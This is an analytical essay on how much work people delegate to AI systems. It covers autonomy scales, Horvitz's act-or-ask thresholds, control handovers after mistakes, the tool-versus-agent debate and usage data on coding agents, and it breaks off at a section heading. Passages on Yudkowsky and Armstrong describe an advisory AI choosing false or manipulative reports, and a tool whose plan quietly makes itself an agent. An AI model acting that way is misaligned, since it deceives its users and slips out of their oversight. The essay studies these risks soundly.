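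In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argue against a single scale of autonomy because the word covers two different things. Self-sufficiency is how well a machine can manage without help, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control. NASA kept its early Mars rovers under the close control of a large team because a failure would have been expensive, although the rovers could have done more by themselves. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, as when an owner lets a program that can only read a thermometer spend money on fuel. A single number for autonomy does not distinguish the two mistakes.

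They also cite a US Defense Science Board task force that unanimously found the definitions of levels irrelevant to the military's real problems. It observed that a mission consists of many changing functions, often running at once, and that people and computers can divide each one differently. This is a good argument against giving a whole aircraft or rover one level, but it supports setting the degree of delegation separately for each function.

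Their objection that automating one function changes the others also counts against that, because it means nobody can adjust the parts of a task quite independently. An owner who walks into the greenhouse every evening to read the thermometer also notices cracked panes and mould. If a sensor sends the reading to a phone instead, the owner still decides about repairs but knows less about what needs repairing.

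Johnson and colleagues therefore want designers to start from what the person and the machine need from each other at each step. For instance, the owner needs the system's estimate of how likely a remedy is to work before approving it, and the system needs the owner's preferences before it can rank the remedies. Some exchanges are optional but useful, as when one coworker tells another that it has started to rain.

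### Who checks, when to act and how far to help

Falcone and Castelfranchi measure autonomy along dimensions that the ladder mostly leaves out. In their account, a delegate has more autonomy when the delegator specifies the task less exactly, leaves the delegate more decisions, and checks on it less. So even a timer gains some autonomy if nobody ever checks the greenhouse.

A system that checks its work with the same faulty thermometer it used to do the work will find nothing wrong, but an owner who checks everything saves little time. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, recommends that people review at least a sample, because those who delegate routine work may accept the results without checking them. In the earlier invoice example, a program made 300 wrong payments before the monthly review. A manager who checked one payment in ten at random, and could recognise the mistake, would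 find it after ten wrong payments on average, or about a day.

The delegator can also let the delegate judge when to act. Weiss treats this initiative as separate from autonomy, since a program may do a large job without help but start only when asked. Initiative can lead to wasted effort, as when the system turns on the heater after the owner has already lit the stove, and twice the fuel is burned.

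Falcone and Castelfranchi then distinguish five levels of help. Suppose the owner asks a gardener to run the heater overnight to keep the plants above 5 °C, and the gardener finds a broken pane.

| Level of help | What the gardener does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Runs the heater | The heat escapes through the gap and the crop dies |
| Overhelp | Runs the heater and buys a new pane | The owner has already paid a glazier |
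| Critical help | Covers the plants instead of heating them | The owner knows that these covers let frost through |
| Critical overhelp | Covers the plants instead, and buys a new pane | Either of the last two problems |
| Hyper-critical help | Lets the crop freeze, to protect the owner's savings | The owner never gave the gardener a say over the savings |

Help beyond the literal level can cause conflict in three ways. The helper may upset another part of the owner's plan, misjudge what the new action will achieve, or exceed their assigned role. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most such conflicts to end quickly, because the helper means well and the owner usually expects some initiative. They say a helper is entitled to a task when both sides know the owner will not oppose it. An owner can settle this in advance by allowing the covers and forbidding any decision about the savings. Literal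 help avoids all three conflicts but still loses the crop, so strict obedience is not always the safest setting.

The delegate can also change how much is delegated. *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2001) describes adjustment by either side as following from a crisis of trust. The owner may take the job back after losing confidence in the gardener. The gardener may hand part of it back after finding it too difficult, or take on more because the owner has underestimated the gardener's abilities.

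### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Even with all these settings, a machine needs a way to decide when to act. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked one out for office software. Maes and Shneiderman had debated whether programs should act for their users or give them better controls, and Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, wanted to combine the two. His program LookOut analysed each e-mail that a user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to arrange a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it filled in an appointment for the user to correct, asked a question, or did nothing. It learned to make these estimates from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

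Write p for the probability that the person wants the action. Let W be the cost of a wrong action, meaning how much worse it is to act than to hold back when the person does not want the action. Let M be the cost of a missed one, meaning how much worse it is to hold back when the person does want it. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when

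(1 − p) × W < p × M

which rearranges to

p > W ÷ (W + M)

Suppose the greenhouse system could order a delivery of fuel. An unwanted delivery does 9 units of harm, and a missed one does 1, because an owner at home can fetch some logs. The system should then order only if the probability that the owner wants the fuel is above 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9. If the owner is in hospital, nobody can fetch logs, and a missed delivery may also do 9 units of harm. The threshold then falls to 9 ÷ 18, or 0.5. The system should act on weaker evidence because doing nothing is now more harmful, even though it is no better at judging what the owner wants.

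Asking first is a third option. In the example of the owner at home, suppose that the interruption counts as a loss of 0.5 and that the owner always answers correctly. Asking is then better than doing nothing when p is more than 0.5. It is better than acting when 9 × (1 − p) is more than 0.5, or when p is below about 0.94. The system should therefore ask when p is between 0.5 and about 0.94.

| Probability that the owner wants fuel | Expected cost of doing nothing | Cost of asking | Expected cost of ordering | Best choice |
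|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 6.30 | Do nothing |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.70 | Ask |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.27 | Order |

Horvitz notes that the threshold for acting rises when people are concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when they are in a hurry, because a missed action does. LookOut's users could enter their own values for these harms or set the thresholds directly. The program also did less when it was unsure. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week instead of guessing.

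The rule depends on accurate numbers. A program that puts p at 0.97 when the true figure is 0.6 will order fuel without asking when it should have asked. Horvitz studied when users wanted help and found that they needed more time before an offer when the message was longer. But he did not report whether people arranged meetings better with LookOut than without it.

### Matching the arrangement to the task

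Mistakes do more harm in some kinds of task than in others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven features of a task that should affect how much a person or an AI system delegates. Among these, reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects, so drafting an e-mail calls for less caution than sending it. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result, which is simple for a formal proof and hard for open-ended research. Criticality is how much harm a failure would do.

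In Horvitz's terms, an action that nobody can undo has a high W, and a critical task has a high M, a high W or both. Verifiability affects how easily a person can discover a mistake in time to correct it. In the greenhouse, the system can draw the covers back in the morning and the owner can check them through a camera, but nobody can put fruit back on the vine. The owner has to judge inaction the same way, because nobody can revive a frozen plant either.

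Tomašev and colleagues treat monitoring as a separate choice from autonomy. A person can let a machine act on its own and still watch it continuously, check it at intervals, or wait for an alarm. Drawing on organisation theory, they hold that no single arrangement suits every task. Fixed checkpoints may be enough in a stable setting, while a more uncertain one needs a way to call a person in whenever trouble arises. They also observe that close monitoring is expensive, so for some critical tasks a human delegate may cost less than a monitored machine.

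Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, want developers to justify using an agent before they build one. The developers would fill in a record with six criteria:

- nobody can fix the steps in advance;
- the information is too messy for simple rules;
- the job requires actions in several outside systems;
- someone can tell whether the work is going well;
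- the developers can limit the harm;
- the agent should beat a simpler alternative by a margin they have named beforehand.

Some findings would rule out an agent regardless of anything else, such as finding that a fixed procedure already works well enough. For example, if a thermostat keeps frost out of a greenhouse, there would be no need to consider using an agent to do it.

Arora and colleagues apply the six criteria to two examples. A proposed agent for reviewing code fails four of them, because the rules are explicit and the job only involves reading, so they recommend an ordinary prompted model. An agent that coordinates hospital discharges passes all six, on condition that it cuts delays and medication errors by at least 20 percent over 90 patients.

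They then sort the hospital agent's actions into three tiers. The agent may read charts and compare medication lists by itself. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve them. It may never sign a discharge order.

The proposal is a sensible discipline, but Arora and colleagues based it on two invented examples and advice from two experienced practitioners, and they have not yet tested it on real projects. One of its rules is also awkward when the user is absent. High stakes or irreversible actions are supposed to disqualify an agent. The hospital agent passes even though a mistake could harm a patient, because clinicians approve the dangerous steps. The greenhouse owner under anaesthetic also faces high stakes but has nobody to approve the agent's actions.

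### Taking control back after mistakes

A setting that was right at the start of a job may be wrong an hour later. An AI agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, and the misleading output then spoils its next diagnosis. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, built a mathematical model of this problem, in which each mistake makes further mistakes more likely for a while. In outline,

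rate of mistakes now = normal rate + a fading contribution from each past mistake

Suppose an agent normally makes 0.1 mistakes an hour, and each mistake raises that rate by 0.4, an increase that halves every hour. If the agent made one mistake an hour ago and another just now, the rate is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7 an hour, seven times the normal rate. After three more hours without a mistake, it falls to 0.175. A person may therefore have reason to take over after recent mistakes, even if the work still looks fine, and to hand it back after a few hours without any.

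Yan and colleagues looked for such clusters of mistakes in records of AI agents at work. They fitted their model to sessions with coding agents and tested it on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 mistakes. They also analysed 950 runs of a benchmark. In both cases, a model that included past mistakes predicted new ones better than one that did not. They call this evidence exploratory, partly because the mistake labels were provisional. A cluster of mistakes may also mean that the job is hard, in which case the person who takes over will struggle too.

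The switching itself was tested only in a simulation, where a program learned when to move a project between an AI working alone and a person working with AI help. The program's score combined project quality with the costs of labour, risk and switching. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Arrangement | Score when the AI starts | Score when the person starts |
|---|---|---|
| Never switch | −98.1 | −96.0 |
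| Learned switching, using only the number of past mistakes | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Learned switching, using their timing as well | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Approximate best policy, with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

Switching control based on when mistakes happened did better than never switching, whoever started in charge. But the program without that timing information did worse than leaving the person in charge throughout (−97.2 against −96.0). So adjusting how much is delegated can be worse than a fixed arrangement when the adjustments are poor.

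The share of time under human control also depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI went first, the share rose from 0.9 to 73.6 percent as Yan and colleagues tripled the tendency of mistakes to cause more mistakes. When they raised the fixed cost of a person's time from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal value, the share fell from 76.0 to 13.7 percent, mistakes increased, and the final quality of the project fell. Someone who is far away or ill is in effect a supervisor with a very high fixed cost. Under the model, the machine would control such a person's project almost entirely, even though it was no safer than before.

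Yan and colleagues assumed in their simulation that human checking reduces the spread of mistakes, and they chose the size of the reduction. They also assumed that the supervisor learns of each mistake in time. The scores are therefore evidence about which policies work well in the simulation, and whether real teams would gain as much is not yet known.

The handover is not immediate, because the program sets only the rate at which switches occur. At two an hour, the person would wait 30 minutes on average, and in about 14 percent of cases would still not be in control after an hour. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a critical incident may need an immediate override, which their model leaves out.

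### When nobody answers

Most of these methods depend at some point on a person who can receive a message and respond to it. Horvitz's LookOut user was sitting at the computer. If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited a while, apologised and disappeared from the screen. This did little harm because the user could open the calendar later. A greenhouse owner who misses a message may not be able to fix the problem later.

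We can add this to Horvitz's calculation. Let r be the probability that an answer arrives in time. Without an answer, the system has to fall back on acting or doing nothing, whichever has the lower expected cost, and we can call that cost m. If waiting does no harm, asking is worth its price of 0.5 only when

r × m > 0.5

With the owner at home and p at 0.8, doing nothing is the better fallback and m is 0.8, so asking is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer, r, exceeds about 63 percent. With the owner in hospital, both mistakes weighted at 9 and p at 0.5, m is 4.5, and r needs to be only just over 11 percent. High stakes therefore make it worth trying to reach someone who will probably not reply, though in most of those cases the system will still have to decide without a reply. If the owner is under anaesthetic, r is zero and asking is pointless.

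The owner therefore has to decide beforehand what the system may do if they don't answer, and can set a different rule for each action. The system might draw the covers after ten minutes without an answer, spend up to £50 on fuel after an hour, and never pick the fruit without approval. The degree of delegation still changes, since the machine is allowed to do more as the night goes on. But the owner set all of those changes before leaving, and the machine follows a fixed rule in which the lack of an answer is one more input. When the owner is completely out of reach, adjusting the degree of delegation is a more careful way of deciding in advance.

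A person who can be reached may still not be ready to take over. An owner woken by an alarm at three in the morning first has to work out what the system has already done. Designers have hoped that intermediate levels of automation would help by keeping people involved, an idea discussed in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). But Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that the predictions of level-of-automation models often fail to match what operators do in complex systems.

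Control can also pass to another person. In Arora and colleagues' hospital example, the agent hands the case to the clinician on call if the time limit runs out. A hospital can rely on this because it pays someone to be awake and informed. The greenhouse owner could ask a neighbour, who would need a key, a phone by the bed, and enough knowledge of the system to tell a cold night from a broken thermometer.

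## The view that tools do not stay tools

Some writers doubt that owners can choose how much to delegate and then keep to that choice. A spending limit, a rule for unanswered messages and a neighbour with a key all depend on the owner being able to do this. These writers expect that people who start with a program that only gives advice will end up with one that acts, whatever they intended.

People who hold this view give three reasons, any of which could be true if the others were false. The first is that no sharp line separates a tool from an agent. The second, an economic reason, is that a person who approves every step becomes the slowest part of the work, so businesses that remove that person will outcompete those that don't. The third, a technical reason, is that a system that chooses its own actions gets better at answering questions, so even the best adviser will be an agent.

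### Giving advice is also an action

Karnofsky drew the line between displaying the best action and carrying it out. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, answered that displaying the result is harder than it sounds. The full explanation for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a search through billions of possible sequences, which nobody could read. An adviser that people can follow has to pick out a few points. To do that well, it must model what the user believes, predict how each explanation would change those beliefs, and measure which explanation is best. Such a program is already choosing actions, in the form of sentences, for their effect on a person.

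Yudkowsky argued that the obvious ways for the program to score its reports all go wrong. If it scores them by how accurate they turn out to be, it may choose a report that comes true because the user believes it. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide in despair, and the report has come true at no cost. If the program instead scores its reports by how well things turn out, it may say something false because the falsehood gets the user to do the right thing.

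This objection doesn't apply to every tool. Google Maps draws its route by a fixed rule and doesn't test different ways of presenting it to see which one the driver will follow. The problem arises when the reasoning is too complicated to display in full, as it would be in the far more intelligent system Karnofsky had in mind. Yudkowsky accepted that an advice-giving system might be the best design, but he denied that it was obviously the best or that its builders could do without safety research.

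### A test for agents

If a sentence can be an action, we need another way to tell an agent from a tool. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times in four, and slides the other way the rest of the time. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

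0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Suppose the experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. Going right then succeeds only 30 percent of the time, and a real mouse starts going left. A clockwork mouse built to run right would have matched the real one at first, but it would keep running right. Its early success was an accident, like that of a rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it.

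The same method can identify the mouse's goal. If reaching a square no longer affected whether the mouse got cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to how slippery the ice was, because it cares where it ends up only as a way to get cheese.

A thermostat acts by itself all night, but it fails this test of being an agent. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the greenhouse, the thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold and freeze the plants faster. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat many AI systems that learn by trial and error the same way, because the training adapts to the consequences of actions and the finished system usually does not.

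Some programs that only display things still count as agents rather than tools. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends articles or videos. An earlier proposal tried to stop such systems from pushing people towards extreme views by scoring them on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than on real clicks. But if engineers build that model from past users' clicks, it reflects how recommendations changed those users. If people reacted differently to what they saw, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. By this test, the system is steering its users' opinions.

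The test works only if experimenters can change how actions work and the system can learn of the change. The result also depends on which parts of the situation the experimenters include in their model, as the thermostat shows. When a person and a robot pursue exactly the same goal, the test wrongly identifies them as a single agent, which is a problem for studying delegation that works perfectly.

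So the line between tools and agents is real, but it depends on how one describes the system, and it isn't where Karnofsky drew it. That makes it harder to promise that a program is only a tool. But it is no reason to think that tools will become agents over time, which needs a separate argument.

### When the person becomes the slowest step

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, bases the economic argument on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person takes a share h of the time for each decision, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

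1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a supervisor accounts for a fraction h of the delay in each decision, speeding up everything else can make decisions at most 1/h times as fast. If the supervisor accounts for half the delay, the speed can at most double. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second.

The pressure to remove the person also grows as the machine improves. For example, a job might take the machine ten minutes and a person another ten to review.

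| Speed of the machine | Time with the person | Time without the person | Gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 10.1 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 101 times |

A business that would not remove the reviewer to work twice as fast might do so to work a hundred times as fast, even if the unreviewed work were somewhat worse.

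People can also become the main source of mistakes. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which human players team up with programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes decided more and more games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Everyone could see when the human contribution had stopped helping because chess has a clear winner, but this is much harder to see in the settlement of an estate.

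Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already acts without human approval, as when a computer rearranges its memory or a car changes its fuel mix. He thought that human advice usually takes too much effort to get or adds too little.

Amdahl's law is sound, but applying it here assumes that a person handles every job. If the machine in the table's second row takes one minute and the reviewer checks one job in ten, the average time falls to two minutes, which is ten times faster than at the start. The argument is therefore strong against approving every step but much weaker against supervision in general. It also matters only where time is worth money. A thermostat, for example, doesn't need to respond in microseconds.

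### Who gains when AI can work alone

Making a business faster may not raise its workers' pay. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) built a mathematical model that compares an AI that can only advise with one that can also do the work itself. The first kind, which they call non-autonomous, is close to a tool because a person must take on the problem and use the advice.

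Each person in the model has a level of knowledge, z, which is the share of problems that he or she can solve. Less knowledgeable people become workers and deal with problems as they come in. More knowledgeable people become solvers, who help workers who get stuck. Every request takes up a fraction h of a solver's time, so one solver can support

n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

workers with knowledge z. If h is one half and the workers can solve 60 percent of their problems, that makes five workers.

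The two kinds of AI differ in what their advice costs. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful, so some is left over after everyone who wants an AI adviser or assistant has one. If the AI can only advise, the spare computing power earns nothing, and competition drives the price of advice down to zero. If the AI can also work alone, the spare power can earn money by solving problems, and nobody will rent it out as an adviser for less.

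In their illustrations, h is one half, knowledge is spread evenly across the population, and an AI can solve 85 percent of problems. The model's equations then give the following incomes, where 1 is the value of one solved problem.

| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| AI that can only advise | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| AI that can also work alone | 0.43 | 2.00 |

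When AI can only advise and its advice is free, someone who knows nothing can solve 85 percent of problems and keep all the proceeds. When the AI could work alone instead, two such workers have to share an adviser that costs 0.85, half of what they produce. The most knowledgeable person gains from autonomous AI by supervising a team of cheap machine workers, but loses from advisory AI because it competes with human advisers.

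Ide and Talamàs prove that the pattern is general. The least knowledgeable people do at least as well with an AI that only advises as with an autonomous AI, which can also work alone, or with no AI. The most knowledgeable tend to do better with an autonomous AI, while people whose knowledge matches that of the autonomous AI always lose. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, but some of the extra output goes to whoever owns the computers.

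Higher output is a reason to expect pressure for autonomy, as Gwern does. But in the model, a large group also has a reason to vote against autonomy. The model takes a limit on autonomy as given, whether by law or by technology, so it can't be used to predict whether such a limit would last. It also leaves out unemployment by assuming there are always more problems than people and machines can take on. And the most knowledgeable people gain only if the AI is imperfect; they would lose too if it could solve every problem.

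### Does acting make a system better at answering?

Gwern's more ambitious claim is that agents will outperform tools even at giving advice. Suppose a seed company wants to know the temperature at which a new tomato variety dies, to within a hundredth of a degree, and knows only that it lies within a ten-degree range. If the company has to rely on temperatures that past growers recorded, it may need a thousand or more records before two of them fall close enough on either side of the answer. If it can choose the temperature for each test, it can try the middle of the remaining range and discard half of it depending on whether the seedling survives. Ten tests are enough, because ten halvings narrow the range by a factor of 1,024.

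A program can also do better by choosing, for example, which part of a picture to examine closely, how long to work on a hard question, or which examples to study next. Gwern cites AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman only after playing against itself, which led it to positions that had never occurred in human games.

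Most of these advantages don't require any power over the outside world. A program that decides where to look in a photograph can be limited to displaying an answer. AlphaGo's practice games took place inside a computer. Experiments on real tomatoes do affect the world, but a tool could propose each test and leave a gardener to carry it out, as Karnofsky suggested. That would be slow because, by Amdahl's law, the gardener's work would limit the speed of the whole process. The evidence therefore favours systems that direct their own learning, but supports letting them act in the world mainly where experiments are numerous or urgent.

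Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can never be worse than a tool. An agent can always decline to act and just give its answer. Where acting doesn't help, it does as well as the tool, and where acting does help, it does better. In symbols, if T is the set of things that a tool can do, A is the larger set open to an agent, and V(a) is how well option a turns out, then

the highest V(a) in A ≥ the highest V(a) in T

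because adding options to a list cannot lower its maximum. Gwern states two assumptions: the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and it runs for long enough to repay the cost of trying things out.

The first of these is demanding. Suppose that a greenhouse system that acts saves its owner £1 a night, compared with one that only advises, on 90 nights out of 100, but costs £20 a night more if it acts on the other ten. An agent that recognises all ten bad nights and does nothing on them gains £90. An agent that recognises only five of them loses £100 on the rest, leaving its owner £10 worse off than an adviser would. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it does not show that the agents an owner can buy are better than the tools.

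The proof also assumes that V measures what the owner wants. If the agent pursues something slightly different, a longer list of options gives it more ways to go wrong. The proof further assumes that nobody else reacts to the list. The firm that locked in its output, for instance, gained because its rival could see that it would not back down. In such dealings, keeping the option to back down can cost a firm money.

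Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool asked for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing its owner has. Armstrong therefore argues that, for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan need not say this openly, and might have the same effect by getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

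One commenter objected that a tool told to do a particular thing and stop would do just that, and that Google Maps does not send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that a program told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest a plan that makes it an agent. He admitted that he had only a toy example, and that working out how far it applied to real systems would be a much longer project.

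The word "want" makes this sound more sinister than it has to be. If the greenhouse owner asks for the cheapest way to keep the crop alive all winter, an honest advisory tool might well recommend connecting the tool itself to the heater. The owner would probably agree, to avoid getting up at three in the morning. The tool does not have to desire the change, and the owner can refuse it. The worrying case requires a planner that conceals where its plan leads, and Armstrong's argument does not show that ordinary planners would do this.

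### Reasons to expect a division of labour

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in a 2022 essay that machines have their greatest advantage in short tasks with quick, clear feedback, because the world is so unpredictable over longer periods that extra calculation helps less. People who set the strategy and give specialised systems the short tasks might therefore compete with an AI that does everything. This is a reply to the idea that a single agent with long-term goals must win. It gives less support to keeping to simple tools, because the short tasks can go to agents too, and the tasks that AI systems can finish have been getting longer.

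Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), expected AI to develop as a large collection of separate services, each doing a bounded job, with no need for one general agent. Gwern summarises the work as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Narrow programs are easier to test, and a hospital doesn't need its scheduling program to trade shares. But people can connect these services. If a forecasting program triggers an ordering program, which triggers a payment program, the three together buy fuel without anyone's approval. Whether they are three tools or one agent depends on where we draw the boundary, as Kenton and colleagues found with the thermostat.

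The cotton industry also provides a precedent. A spinning mule drew out and twisted thread on hundreds of spindles at once, but a skilled man had to control part of each cycle by hand. Richard Roberts, a Manchester engineer, patented a self-acting mule in 1825, after mill owners troubled by strikes asked him for one. Its promoters expected it to free them from the skilled spinners, who were well paid and well organised.

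Men known as minders were still in charge of self-acting mules at the end of the nineteenth century, and they had strong unions. In *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979), the economic historian William Lazonick attributed their continued position largely to their role as supervisors. Minders directed the assistants who joined broken threads, and mill owners found it convenient to leave that to them. Other historians have put more weight on the skill that the supposedly automatic machine still required.

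The self-acting mule replaced the hand-operated one, so its history does little to show that tools survive. But it is good evidence against the common inference that once a machine can perform an operation by itself, the person beside it will soon be gone. The minders' position depended on work that the inventor had not automated and on an organisation that the owners found costly to change.

### What became of the 2012 prediction

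Karnofsky predicted in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how very general AI would work. In 2023, a LessWrong post, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked how this had turned out. One commenter credited him with partly foreseeing programs that generate text on request, but thought Gwern was proving right in the end, because developers were turning those programs into agents as fast as they could.

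To do so, they needed only the sort of add-on program that Tallinn had warned about, not a new kind of intelligence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The same model can answer a question in one window and edit files in another.

Agents of this kind are now in wide use, at least among programmers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 4.5 percent of all public changes to code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. That is about 2.6 million changes a week.

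People give these agents less freedom than one might expect from the numbers. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works after receiving an instruction before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of these turns last less than about 45 seconds. The longest, one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and ambition partly caused it.

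People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. Newer users let the agent work without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

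Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 percent in the simplest tasks to 67 percent in complex work. This fits the economic argument, since approving every step takes the most work when there are many steps.

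These figures come from one company, which sells the product and used its own model to classify the actions. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result and undo most mistakes. The data also end in early 2026, and the models have improved since. At that time, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a figure of "at least" 16 hours for the later Claude Mythos Preview. These estimates measure how hard a task is for a person, and are weak evidence of how long anyone leaves the machine alone.

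Karnofsky was right that people could build very capable systems that only answer questions, and for some years most people used systems of that kind, but he was wrong to expect software to stay that way by default. Gwern predicted the direction better, though the typical agent in these data still works for under a minute before stopping, usually with a person nearby.

The slow step Gwern described has now appeared at the companies that build the agents. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and to limit further progress. A company in that position can hire more reviewers so that a person still checks every change, or it can give that up and check only a sample of the work or have another program do the checking.

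## How closely the machine's goal must match the person's

A company that stops checking every change relies on its programs to work towards what it actually wants. People who approve each step rely on this much less, because they can refuse a step that serves the wrong goal. Supporters of tools fear that even a small mismatch between the machine's goal and the person's can be ruinous once nobody is watching, while supporters of delegation answer that an imperfect helper is often better than none. Both can be right, depending on how far the two goals differ and how soon someone can step in.

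### A machine that nobody can stop in time

Norbert Wiener, who had helped write the 1943 essay on feedback, later set a strict standard for machines that work so fast, with effects so hard to undo, that people lack the information to intervene before the work is finished. Anyone who uses such a machine, Wiener (1960) wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

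His example was a bottle factory that someone has programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Say the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day at 20p each. After 180 days without orders, the owner has 1.8 million unwanted bottles and has spent £360,000 on them. As long as customers kept buying, "make as many bottles as possible" and "make money" called for the same actions, so nothing revealed the difference. In outline,

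damage = harm per day × days until someone notices and stops the machine

A closer match between the machine's goal and the person's reduces the harm done each day, and better supervision stops the harm sooner. Wiener's standard applies when supervision comes too late to help.

An off switch does not solve the problem by itself. The factory owner could have halted production any day, but did not know that the bottles weren't selling. Wiener compared the owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they send back no sense of where the limbs are. He therefore wanted people's understanding of their machines to develop as fast as the machines' performance.

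Wiener doubted that it would, especially with machines that learn. An IBM checkers program reviewed past games and changed the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," Wiener wrote, and he recalled the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. Aristotle's master wanted instruments that would both obey and anticipate, but on Wiener's view he would have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

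Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer who lost to the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by rules the programmer also set. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes his claim that, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in".

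Samuel was right that the machine's goal comes from a person. The bottle factory made bottles because its owner had asked for them, so a more careful instruction might have prevented the loss. But Wiener had said much the same. In a 1949 draft article that the *New York Times* did not print at the time, he predicted that machines would do what we ask and not "what we ought to ask them to do". Three years later he blamed the danger on "our own stupidities and shortcomings", a remark that Samuel (1981) quoted back at him in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*.

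They largely agreed about where a machine's goals come from but disagreed about whether this was reassuring. The weak point in Samuel's reply is the word "derived", because people can write a rule without knowing everything that follows from it. Creative Computing (1977) calls it a mistake to think that programmers can predict a program's behaviour because they wrote it, since this ignores how complex the processing is in a machine that solves problems or learns. Samuel had seen a harmless case of this unpredictability in his own checkers program.

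In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject no threat to man and argued that people should in fairness delegate some problems to machines. By 1981, after two decades of experience, he considered Wiener's later fears largely unjustified because computers had done so much good. In the same comments, though, he observed that people had used computers mainly to store and process information, and that the automatic factory was still not fully realised. The good record therefore came mostly from machines that left the action to people, whereas Wiener had worried about machines that acted on their own.

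### What a small mismatch costs

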